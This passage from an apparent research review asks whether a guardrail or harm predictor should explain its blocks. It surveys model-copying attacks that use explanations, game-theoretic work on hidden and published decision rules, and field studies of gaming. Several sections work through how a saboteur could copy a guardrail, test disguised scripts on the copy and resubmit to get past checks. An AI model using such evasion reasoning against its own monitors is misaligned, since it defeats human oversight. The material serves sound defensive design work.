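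An attacker with realistic records to submit reached a fidelity of about 94% on the census data, 93% on the reoffending data and 98% on the credit data after 1,000 queries. An attacker who knew only how common each feature's values were, and not how the features were correlated, still reached about 93% on the census data. One who knew neither, and submitted random combinations of values, reached about 85%. Knowing the target model's design made little difference to fidelity, but receiving several counterfactuals per query raised it further.

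These results show that a modest number of counterfactuals can be enough for a good copy, but they are weaker evidence of how much the counterfactuals helped. The comparison attacker, who saw only verdicts, made 8,059 queries on the census data and got a copy with 81% fidelity and 76% accuracy. About 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that predicted this for everyone would be just as accurate. The comparison copy may have learned to do little more than make that prediction.

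Counterfactuals prevent this failure because each one has the opposite verdict to its query, so the copy is trained on equal numbers of both verdicts. An attacker without explanations could have balanced the training examples in other ways, but Aïvodji and colleagues did not test this. The 85% for random records looks much less impressive when the comparison copy scores 81% and may be giving nearly everyone the same answer.

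Their results may also understate the leakage, because the attack used its counterfactuals inefficiently. Wang and colleagues noticed that a copy trained this way tends to place its decision boundary midway between each query and its counterfactual, although the true boundary runs close to the counterfactual. Their DualCF attack avoids this by training the copy on counterfactuals from both sides, and it gets better copies from fewer queries. An experiment measures only what one attacker extracted, and a better method may extract more from the same answers.

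### Attributions on tables and single pixels

In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), who also wrote the 2026 review, ran an attack that used feature attributions to decide which features to change in the next query. The attributions came from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the target's behaviour around one input. The targets were mostly simple models trained on six tables of data, such as measurements of flowers and of tumours.

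Some models could be copied with few queries. Using 1,000 queries with SHAP explanations, AUTOLYCUS copied a logistic regression trained on census data with 99.8% fidelity, while an older equation-solving attack needed 1,485 queries for an exact copy. For a decision tree trained on the same data, AUTOLYCUS reached 93.7% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while an older method needed 18,323 for an exact copy. The decision tree counts are not directly comparable, because nobody knows how many more queries AUTOLYCUS would have needed for the remaining 6.3%.

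The numbers for the older attacks also came from other papers. Oksuz and colleagues simulated only one comparison attacker themselves. It sent no queries and trained a copy on the few examples that every attacker in the study had at the start. The gap between this attacker and AUTOLYCUS therefore reflects the value of both the queries and the explanations. On the tumour data, some of the copies made without queries were already good. On a mushroom dataset, the attack with SHAP hardly improved on the copies made without queries for most kinds of model, however many queries it made.

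For images, attributions to single pixels made the attack useless. One pixel has almost no influence on what a picture shows, so the pixel scores didn't help the attacker decide what to change next. Something similar could happen with a harm predictor that scored every word of a script separately. Attributions to larger units, such as "no recent backup", would be easier for both an attacker and an honest employee to use.

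In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues wrote that AUTOLYCUS had copied one tumour model with 6.4 times fewer queries than the equation-solving attack. They had inferred that attack's query count from other datasets because nobody had published one for the tumour data. In their 2026 review, they instead state that no direct ratio can be established.

### Explanations that attackers make themselves

An attacker can sometimes produce the explanation even when the target model withholds it, and this finding limits what withholding can achieve more than any other. Anyone who sees numerical outputs can estimate a gradient by changing each part of the input slightly and comparing the results. Milli and colleagues use this method to make their theoretical attack work without explanations. It requires about one extra query for each number in the input, or 784 for a small digit image.

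*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes a later, easier attack, which divides an image into patches of neighbouring pixels and measures how the output responds to each patch. This gives the attacker something close to a feature attribution, even though the target returns only predictions. LIME similarly needs only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so if a service withholds LIME explanations, users with enough queries could still compute them.

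*Explanation Leaks* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) included attacks on target models that gave no explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attackers derived their own attribution maps and kept part of the advantage that the target's explanations would have given them. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a different kind of attack, which reconstructs private images that people have submitted to a model. Substitute explanations improved this attack too when the target gave none.

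An explanation that the attacker calculates from predictions adds no information to them and can only help the attacker use them better. If a copying experiment compares an attacker who receives explanations with one who never thinks of deriving them, part of the measured gain comes from the better method. Marginal leakage is therefore more fairly measured against the best attacker who has predictions alone. By that standard, explanations reveal less than some studies suggest, and withholding them protects less.

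Withholding explanations still means an attacker needs more queries to copy a model. *VidModEx*, a 2025 workshop paper on copying models, notes that the queries needed to estimate gradients often limit how well such attacks perform. The gradient experiments give a rough idea of how many more queries are needed. Copying from predictions alone took eight times as many queries as copying from explanations in MEGEX, and between ten and a hundred times as many for most of Milli's networks. An attacker can easily make the extra queries if they are free and nobody monitors them, but the increase matters much more if, for example, each account gets 50 queries a day.

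Attackers also have a much harder time estimating gradients if the guardrail displays only a verdict and no score, because most small changes to an input leave the verdict the same. They can still sometimes derive an explanation from verdicts alone. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Yao Ma and colleagues that did this with a limit of 500 queries. It estimated which features mattered and used them to identify some of the records in the target's training data. That was an easier goal than copying the whole model, and the attack succeeded only for records that were especially exposed.

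### From a copied model to an approved plan

None of the 13 copying studies attacked a harm predictor or a model that processes text. The targets classified images, tables or graphs, and many were small enough to train on a laptop. The study closest in purpose was *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2021), in which counterfactuals produced better copies of cybersecurity classifiers than predictions alone did. Oksuz and colleagues say there is little mature research on attacks against text and language-model interfaces.

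It is hard to say whether explanations would be more or less helpful for copying a large language model that checks scripts. They might help less, because their benefit in Milli's experiments shrank as the networks grew, or more, because the matched comparison by Yan, Hou and colleagues found larger gains on harder tasks. Both patterns come from a few image classifiers, and a language model's written reasons have little in common with the gradients and attribution maps in these experiments.

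A copy of a harm predictor could also have high fidelity and still be useless to a saboteur. Suppose the online shop's guardrail blocks 5% of the scripts that employees submit. A copy that approves every script would agree with the guardrail 95% of the time, more than the 93% in the census experiment, but a saboteur couldn't use it to find out which scripts get blocked. An informative study of harm predictors would need to report fidelity separately for blocked plans, and preferably for plans that someone has disguised.

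A copy is useful to a saboteur because they can test disguises on it in private. Suppose the saboteur's script could be disguised in 1,000 ways, and the real guardrail would approve five of them. If the copy correctly judges 93% of the disguises the guardrail would approve and 93% of those it would reject, it will approve about 75, including about 70 by mistake. Only one in 16 of the disguises that pass the copy will also pass the guardrail, but that is still far better than the one in 200 the saboteur would get by submitting disguises at random.

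But if the copy took 1,000 queries to build, the saboteur has used more queries than the copy could save on this script. Copying makes sense if the saboteur has many plans to disguise, or if the queries that build the copy look innocent while a series of blocked scripts would attract attention. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack could send all its queries in one batch, without adapting them to earlier answers, and that an operator would find it very difficult to tell such queries from ordinary use.

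Copying experiments don't measure how much an explanation helps a saboteur who never builds a copy. Oksuz and colleagues' review covers evasion attacks only if they also aim to copy a model or recover private data. A simulation in which an attacker copies a model with 2.5 million queries is also weak evidence about an employee who submits three scripts a week and reads the reason when one is blocked.

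## Game-theoretic models of hiding or publishing a decision rule

An operator who expects users to learn the rule can choose one that still works when everyone knows it. Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features and get a more favourable decision. Its models compare the errors made under published and hidden rules, and several results favour publication even for a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy. But the models mostly describe loans, school admissions and hiring, and guardrails differ from these in ways that can reverse these results.

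### Rules that allow for gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the standard game between a decision-maker and the people it judges:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which turns a list of features x into a verdict of +1 (approved) or −1 (rejected), and commits to using it.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features from x to x′, at a cost of c(x, x′).
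3. The person receives f(x′) − c(x, x′). The decision-maker succeeds if the verdict matches h(x), the correct verdict for the original features.

Approval is worth 2 more than rejection, so someone whom the rule would reject makes the least costly change that wins approval if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

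Because h depends on the original features, every change counts as gaming in the model, even adding a real backup that makes a harmful script safe. The model therefore assumes the most doubtful premise in the argument for withholding explanations. Even with that premise, it doesn't follow that secrecy is best.

Suppose the online shop gives each script a safety score from 0 to 100. Scripts that start at 50 or above are harmless, and all others are harmful. Users can raise the score with cosmetic changes, and they will add up to 10 points to get approved. If the shop publishes a pass mark of 50, every user with a harmful script between 40 and 50 gets it approved by touching it up. If the shop publishes a pass mark of 60, nobody who starts below 50 will reach it, and users with harmless scripts between 50 and 60 will add the points they need. Every verdict is then correct, even though everyone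 knows the rule. But some honest users have to make pointless changes. Researchers use the term "social burden" for the average effort that deserving people must make to pass.

Finding such a rule is harder with many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule close to the best possible one when the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed even a little, although the researchers had only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

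Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. They acknowledge that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance.

### The price of opacity

What if a decision-maker prepares its rule for gaming and then hides it anyway? Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, assume that people will guess the rule, for example from their friends' results, and change their features to satisfy the guess. If f is the real rule and f̂ is the guess, err(f, f̂) is the share of people who get the wrong verdict. The price of opacity is the extra error that comes from hiding the rule:

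price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Suppose the shop hides its pass mark of 60 and users guess that it is 58. Users whose scripts score between 48 and 58 raise them to exactly 58, and those whose scripts score between 58 and 60 change nothing because they think they have already passed. The guardrail blocks both groups. Because the guess is wrong by two points, the shop now blocks every harmless script in a ten-point range.

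| Pass mark | Published | Hidden, and users guess 2 points too low | Hidden, and users guess 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No errors | Blocks harmless scripts from 50 to 60 | Blocks harmless scripts from 50 to 52 |
| 50 | Approves harmful scripts from 40 to 50 | No errors | Approves harmful scripts from 42 to 50 |

The error grows because each change takes effort or money, so people stop as soon as they think they have done enough. They gather at the pass mark they believe in, and if it is slightly below the real one, they all fail. A guess that is too high does less harm, because it only discourages the few users who could have reached the real pass mark but not the imagined one.

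With a pass mark of 50, hiding the rule reduces errors, so the price of opacity is negative. The shop had not allowed for gaming, and the users' wrong guesses make up for that. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in a simulation where the population was a mixture of two bell curves.

The paper proves that the price must be positive under a simple condition. If the rule is public, everyone for whom passing is worth the effort passes. Hiding the same rule can therefore turn approvals into rejections, but never the reverse. Let E⁺ be the share of people who deserved the approval they lost and E⁻ the share who did not. Hiding adds E⁺ to the error and removes E⁻, so the price is E⁺ − E⁻. The published rule wrongly approved everyone counted in E⁻, so E⁻ cannot exceed that rule's error, err(f, f). The price is therefore positive whenever E⁺ + E⁻, the share of people whose verdict changes,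 is more than twice that error. If hiding changes the verdict for 20% of people and the published rule is wrong about 4%, the price is at least 12 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues used simulations to measure how much hiding a decision rule raises its error rate. In one, each person had a single feature drawn from a bell curve and could guess the rule almost perfectly from about 30 past verdicts. The increase in error still levelled off at around 30 percentage points. They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, and took the site's own risk grades as the correct verdicts. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when simulated borrowers had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096.

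Hiding the rule hurt borrowers with little information the most. Of the deserving borrowers who had few examples and whom the published rule would have approved, roughly half lost the loan when the rule was hidden. The researchers also used the site's real social network to work out what particular borrowers could have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have qualified with her original application, but the lender had rejected all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. An employee who submits three scripts a year also has few examples to learn from, whereas a saboteur has good reason to collect them.

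The price of opacity compares hiding a rule with publishing the same rule, but an operator who plans to hide its rule could choose a different one. If the shop knew that users would guess two points too low, it could set a hidden pass mark of 50. It would then make no errors, and no honest user would have to change anything, which is better than publishing a pass mark of 60. But if the guesses were too high, it would approve most of the harmful scripts between 40 and 50. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who knows how people will respond to a hidden rule can learn a nearly optimal rule from enough data, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic. An operator might get some of it from a guardrail's logs, which record how users change their plans after a block.

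Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed a measure that works the other way round. Their price of transparency is the decision-maker's error when people know the rule, divided by its error when they don't. The measure assumes that people who don't know the rule report their features truthfully. Hiding the rule then removes all gaming, so the ratio is never below 1 and publishing the rule never reduces error. For example, if people's true quality and their exaggerations follow separate bell curves of the same width, and the decision-maker sorts people into two groups, the ratio is about 1.48. Publishing the rule therefore raises the average squared error by about 48%.

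The two measures lead to opposite conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about what uninformed people do. An employee with a first script may well submit it unchanged, as Akyol and colleagues assume, while a saboteur is more likely to guess. How many people do each has to be measured, and a field experiment in Kenya has estimated the loss from transparency with real users.

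### Learning from earlier versions of the rule

People who cannot see the current rule may still know earlier versions of it. Universities, for instance, often publish the previous year's cut-off scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models this situation. The decision-maker judges people one at a time, learns the correct verdict after each decision and may then revise the rule. If the rule is public, each person responds to the current version. If it is hidden, they respond to a weighted average of all earlier versions, in which each version has γ times the weight of the next one. The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that people give more weight to older versions.

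The results give an upper bound on the number of mistakes a decision-maker will make. With a public rule, this bound is proportional to the complexity of the set of possible rules and to the largest number of forms that one person's features can take. With a hidden rule, the bound that Shao and colleagues prove is larger by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) and by a further factor k, apart from a logarithmic term, where k is the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same. They prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but leave open whether both can apply in full at once.

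The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from people's memory of old rules. Suppose employees can use either a signed form or a log entry to show that a backup exists. The guardrail used to accept only the form, and the shop changes it to accept only the log entry. If the shop keeps the change secret, honest employees keep sending the form and the guardrail keeps blocking them. After a long history, the new rule takes seven rounds to make up more than half of the weighted average if γ = 0.9, and 69 rounds if γ = 0.99.

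The factor k arises because the decision-maker learns less from its mistakes when the rule is hidden. If the rule is public, people who cannot pass have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the original features and can work out which kind of person it wrongly rejected. If the rule is hidden, people may disguise their features even when this cannot help them. Several kinds of people may then look alike, so the decision-maker learns that it made a mistake but cannot tell which kind of person it misjudged.

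To limit the damage, Shao and colleagues' algorithm changes the hidden rule only after repeated mistakes (12 if γ = 0.9), which gives people's beliefs time to catch up with the current version. The guarantee therefore depends on leaving the rule unchanged until people have more or less learned it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep it secret.

These are worst-case bounds, so hiding a rule need not cause this many mistakes in practice. They also assume that some possible rule makes no mistakes and that the decision-maker's method uses no randomness. For a guardrail, the most troublesome assumption is that the decision-maker always learns the correct verdict. If the shop blocks a script, the script never runs, so the shop may never find out whether it would have caused harm.

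### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also truthfully reveal part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people start with a list of rules the decision-maker might be using and a probability for each. The decision-maker may shorten the list, as long as the real rule stays on it. People then make the change that maximizes their chance of approval minus the cost of the change.

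In the simplest example, two-thirds of the population deserve approval and one-third do not. The possible rules are to approve only the deserving, only the undeserving or nobody, and people consider all three equally likely. The decision-maker in fact approves only the deserving. Imitating a deserving person lowers an undeserving person's utility by 0.75, and being approved raises it by 1. If the decision-maker publishes the rule, every undeserving person imitates and gets approved, so only two-thirds of verdicts are correct.

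If the decision-maker instead says that it will approve either only the deserving or only the undeserving, an undeserving person has a 50% chance of approval with or without imitation, and so has no reason to imitate. Nobody changes anything, and every verdict is correct. Partial disclosure therefore works better than full disclosure here, but saying nothing would have worked just as well. Each person would have had a one-in-three chance of approval whether or not they imitated, so again nobody would have imitated.

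Cohen and colleagues give another example in which partial disclosure works better than either full disclosure or no disclosure. Translated to the shop's safety score, their example has two equally common scripts, a harmful one that starts at 0 and a harmless one that starts at 40. Each extra point lowers the user's payoff by 1, and approval raises it by 100. The pass mark is 50, but users believe there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

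| What the shop tells users | Harmful script, starting at 0 | Harmless script, starting at 40 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass mark is 50 | User raises it to 50; approved | User raises it to 50; approved | Half |
| Nothing | User raises it to 70; approved | User raises it to 70; approved | Half |
| The pass mark is 10 or 50 | User raises it to 10; blocked | User raises it to 50; approved | All |

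The partial message leaves users believing that the pass mark is 10 with probability two-thirds and 50 with probability one-third. Raising the harmful script to 10 then has an expected value of 67 − 10 = 57, while raising it to 50 guarantees approval but is worth only 100 − 50 = 50. The user therefore raises it only to 10, and the script fails. The author of the harmless script needs only ten more points to be certain of approval, so adding them is worthwhile. The message works because it makes a small, uncertain improvement attractive only to the user with the harmful script. To find such a message, the shop has to know what users believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

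*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a decision-maker who may not know people's beliefs. The decision-maker announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. People assume the worst, so they change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. For example, an employer might announce that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A cautious applicant has to prepare for both, which is easier for someone who is already good at both. The shop could announce that it will check either the backup log or the list of deleted records, so that a cautious forger has to fake both.

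In a simulation with two features, a rule that ignored gaming got 62.9% of verdicts right, and a single published rule that allowed for gaming got 88.4%. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. Each rule had a straight boundary, but people who changed their features had to satisfy several rules at once, so they faced a boundary with corners. People who deserved approval could reach the right side of it more easily, so the announced set could be more accurate than any single straight boundary would have been if nobody had changed anything. Hikri and Rosenfeld built the data from three such rules, so the result shows that an announced set can beat both extremes, but not how often it will.

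Their experiment with US employment data and simulated responses is closer to practice. Accuracy rose as they allowed the announced range of rules to widen, then levelled off. But when they trained a rule for full disclosure and made the announcement vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance on these data. Operators who already have a guardrail cannot expect to improve it by describing it more vaguely.

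For a fixed rule, adding rules to the announced set never reduces the social burden and often increases it, because deserving people have more rules to satisfy. But if the decision-maker chooses the rule and the set together, being allowed to announce a larger set can lower the burden. In one of Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulations, the burden first fell as they allowed more rules, then rose moderately.

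Announcing a range for the pass mark alone has a more limited effect. If the shop uses a pass mark of 50 and announces that it is somewhere between 50 and 60, cautious users aim for 60. Those who start below 50 cannot reach 60 and give up, so the shop makes no errors. Publishing a pass mark of 60 would be just as accurate, but with the range, honest users who change nothing still pass. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the pass mark of a linear score is equivalent to making changes harder, so it can discourage gaming but cannot produce a boundary with corners.

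All these messages go to everybody. A decision-maker could also choose which explanation each person receives.

### Unequal costs and determined users

Most of these results count a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection as equally bad. That may be roughly right for small loans, but a missed harm can be far worse than a wrongful block. Suppose that users submit 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and that the shop can either hide or publish its rule, with these invented results:

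| Policy | Harmful plans approved | Harmless plans blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | 2 | 990 | 992 |
| Published rule | 6 | 396 | 402 |
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Publishing the rule gives an error rate 5.9 percentage points lower than hiding it, a difference called the "price of opacity". But having no guardrail gives the lowest error rate of all, so total error is the wrong measure when harmful plans are rare.

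Let a missed harm be K times as bad as a wrongful block. The total loss, measured in wrongful blocks, is 2K + 990 with the hidden rule, 6K + 396 with the published one and 100K with no guardrail. The shop should therefore have no guardrail if K is below about 4.2, publish its rule if K is between 4.2 and 148.5, and hide it if K is higher. If a wrongful block wastes $100 worth of work, hiding the rule is better than publishing it once the average missed harm costs more than $14,850. Losing a customer database could easily cost more than that, but a badly formatted report would not.

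Ghalme and colleagues' result about lost approvals explains the figure of 148.5. Hiding a given rule can only turn approvals into blocks. In this case it blocks 594 more harmless plans and 4 more harmful ones, or 148.5 harmless plans for each harmful one. Cohen and colleagues prove something similar for rules with a pass mark. Full disclosure gives the lowest possible rate of wrongful rejections, but disclosing nothing never produces a higher rate of wrongful approvals than full disclosure. Within these models, secrecy is therefore the cautious choice, but it helps only if the published rule would have let some harm through. The shop in the earlier example made no errors with a published pass mark of 60, so hiding the rule could only block harmless scripts.

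A shop that worries about missed harms could instead publish a stricter rule. If that rule also missed only two harmful plans but blocked fewer than 990 harmless ones, it would be better than the hidden rule at any value of K. Whether such a rule exists depends on how much effort malicious users will make. The standard model assumes that approval is worth the same to everyone, which is unrealistic for sabotage. Suppose ordinary users will add up to 10 points to a script's score but a saboteur will add up to 40. To keep out every saboteur who starts below 50, the shop would have to publish a pass mark of 90, which would block all harmless scripts that start between 50 and 80.

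Secrecy may not stop determined users either. Hiding the rule catches people who do the minimum they think necessary, but a saboteur with a lot at stake can leave a safety margin. If the hidden pass mark is 60 and a saboteur's script starts at 45, adding all 40 points brings it to 85, and the shop approves it. An honest employee who wants to save time is more likely to stop just short. However, overshooting works only if the user knows which changes raise the score. In the loan simulation, some borrowers with 128 examples made changes in seemingly arbitrary directions. Hiding which features matter is therefore likely to hinder a saboteur more than hiding the pass mark.

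Resubmission further weakens the case for secrecy. In most of these models each person submits once, but a guardrail's users can often try again. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the user whose harmful script failed with a score of 10 now knows that the pass mark is 50. That user would readily add 40 points to get an approval worth 100, so partial disclosure loses its advantage.

The same can happen in the case with 10,000 plans. The hidden rule approves 2% of harmful plans. If each malicious user can make three unrelated attempts, about 5.9% will succeed, almost as many as with the published rule. With four attempts, the figure rises to 7.8%, so the hidden rule would let through more harm than the published one, while honest users would still face more wrongful blocks on their first attempt. Extra attempts add little when the rule is public, because users can work out the verdict before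 submitting. If the shop allowed only two attempts, the hidden rule would miss about four harmful plans, still fewer than the published rule. But if the number of wrongful blocks stayed the same, K would have to be above about 291 for secrecy to be the better choice.

Real attempts are usually related. A user who learns from each blocked attempt may succeed sooner than these figures indicate, and one who keeps trying variations of the same bad idea may never succeed.

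In the game-theoretic models, everyone who sees the rule can work out its verdicts, but this wouldn't be true of a large predictor. If the shop released a language model with billions of parameters, most employees would still have to guess its verdicts, while a skilled saboteur could run it privately and test any number of disguises. Publication helps in the game-theoretic models because honest people learn what they have to do to pass. The shop could tell them much of this by stating clear requirements, such as a working backup, and keep the predictor itself private.

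## Field studies of people who learn how they are scored

Whether secrecy helps a decision-maker depends largely on what people do when they don't know the rule. Game-theoretic models are built on assumptions about this behavior. Field studies can measure it, but their results differ. Disclosure made scores less accurate in an experiment in Kenya, and it preceded large-scale cheating in Colombia. On the discussion site Reddit, people who received a reason for the removal of a post later broke fewer rules.

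### A phone app in Nairobi

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. This gives applicants a reason to use their phones as good customers do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated this arrangement with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app paid people each week for using their phones as, for example, a high earner would. The researchers had surveyed participants about their income and other characteristics at the start, so they could compare what the app paid with what it should have paid.

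They first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their normal phone use. In others the app offered a random price for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ units costs a person ½cΔ². If each unit earns β, the person gains

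βΔ − ½cΔ²,

which is largest when Δ = β/c. The response to a random price therefore reveals c. With prices in cents, c was about 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received, which require somebody else to ring. At one cent each, the model has a typical person send 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. People also differed from one another. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

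The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule, each with at most three features. The standard kind uses the weights that best predict a characteristic from normal phone use. Its rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The gaming-aware kind expects people to respond to the weights. For a single behaviour x, it minimises the average of

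(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the right payment, α is a constant and β/c is the expected response. If everybody shifted by the same amount, the rule could simply subtract the shift. But people shift by different amounts, so a behaviour that is easy to change becomes a noisier signal, and the method usually gives it less weight. For income, it cut the deduction for texts sent by 73% and the payment for calls by only 13%, although it also added a deduction for evening texts.

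In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned which characteristic the app looked for, which kind of rule it used and how much participants knew. Some participants learned only the goal and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what any pattern of phone use would earn. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a formula that paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants had to accept a week's challenge before they saw the formula, so it could not influence who accepted. Differences between the people who saw a formula and those who didn't are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

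The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics.

| What participants faced | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing phone use | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the gaming-aware rule and disclosing it raised error by 9.3%, slightly more than the 8% or so reported in an earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Both increases are measured against the hidden standard rule, and both are fairly uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The gaming-aware rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden. Preparing for gaming more than halved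 the increase in error from disclosure but did not eliminate it, and both hidden rules were more accurate than either disclosed rule.

In the experiment, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour among participants who had not seen the formula went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who had. Without the formula, people who wanted to pass for high earners appear to have sent more texts and made fewer calls when the rule rewarded the opposite, although these estimates are too noisy to be sure. Their wrong guesses did little damage, since the standard rule's error was $3.78 with the formula hidden and $3.66 when participants had nothing to gain. This result is closer to the model by Akyol and colleagues, in which uninformed people leave their features alone, than to the one by Ghalme and colleagues, in which wrong guesses do the decision-maker serious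 harm. One reason may be that the payment rose a little with every call instead of depending on a pass mark that people could narrowly miss.

People who were told the standard rule reduced its accuracy less than the researchers' model predicted. The model put the rule's error after disclosure at $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Models that assume everyone games as well as they can may therefore overstate the harm of disclosure.

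Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to guardrails. The app openly invited people to game it, for only a few dollars a week. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so the income rule was weak to begin with. Making more calls doesn't make anyone richer, so no response could count as genuine improvement. Secrecy had to hold for only a week at a time, with no feedback until the payout. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a more patient attacker, a borrower who worked out a digital lender's algorithm without any explanation by studying its approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

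### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance. Municipal interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. City families scoring 47 or less qualified. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

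At some point after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared in the scores, with many families at or just below 47 and far fewer just above it, and the break grew in the following years. Families who score 47 and 48 are about equally poor, so an honest census should record similar numbers of each. Somebody has therefore probably moved families across the cutoff. Economists call this pattern bunching, and it can reveal cheating even when nobody can tell which records are false.

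Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything from a low score. They found no break at 47, so a recession in 1999 doesn't explain the break in the actual scores. The formula doesn't explain it either, because its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers spread smoothly across the threshold. Interviewers had also not shifted much towards poorer neighbourhoods.

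The records also contain more direct signs of fraud. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had mainly changed the answers rather than the final scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

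The likely motive was votes, since the break was larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before polling day. Before the formula came out, some mayors had used a cruder method, holding more census interviews shortly before elections because many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of around 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Disclosure did not cause all of them, since the period begins three years before the government released the formula. The study also had no comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. Residents were learning at about the same time that they needed a low score and not just an interview,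 which made a lowered score worth more to a politician. The timing and the exact position of the break make it likely that disclosure contributed, but the study can't isolate how much.

The municipalities had used the scoring program themselves from the start. Because the score was a weighted sum, officials could have entered invented answers and worked out the weights from the results. But the break appeared only after they had the formula. This is some evidence that people who could work out a rule often don't do so until someone gives it to them, although the change in motive may explain part of the delay.

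The government replaced the questionnaire and formula in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but the gaming continued. Camacho and Conover mention a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and co-workers that found manipulation by individuals in the second census. People can also guess what counts from the questions. In an Indonesian study that Björkegren and colleagues describe, adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning them by 16% in a later survey. Employees who have to fill in a field marked "date of last backup" can likewise guess that backups affect a guardrail's verdict, even if the verdict is never explained.

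Camacho and Conover also ask whether the cheating was necessarily bad. If the formula had misjudged some families who really needed help, lowering their scores corrected a mistake. Similarly, a user who tricks a guardrail into approving a harmless script that it had wrongly flagged does no harm on that occasion.

### Explained removals on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion boards, each with its own rules and moderators. Moderators and their automated tools remove about a fifth of all posts and explain only some of the removals. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Users also learned the board's customs from many of the explanations.

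*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) treats it as established that explanations reduce later violations, but comparing removals with and without explanations cannot separate the effect of explaining from selection, because moderators choose which removals to explain. They may explain more often to people who seem willing to learn, and the boards that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules. Either would lead to fewer later removals even if nobody read the explanations.

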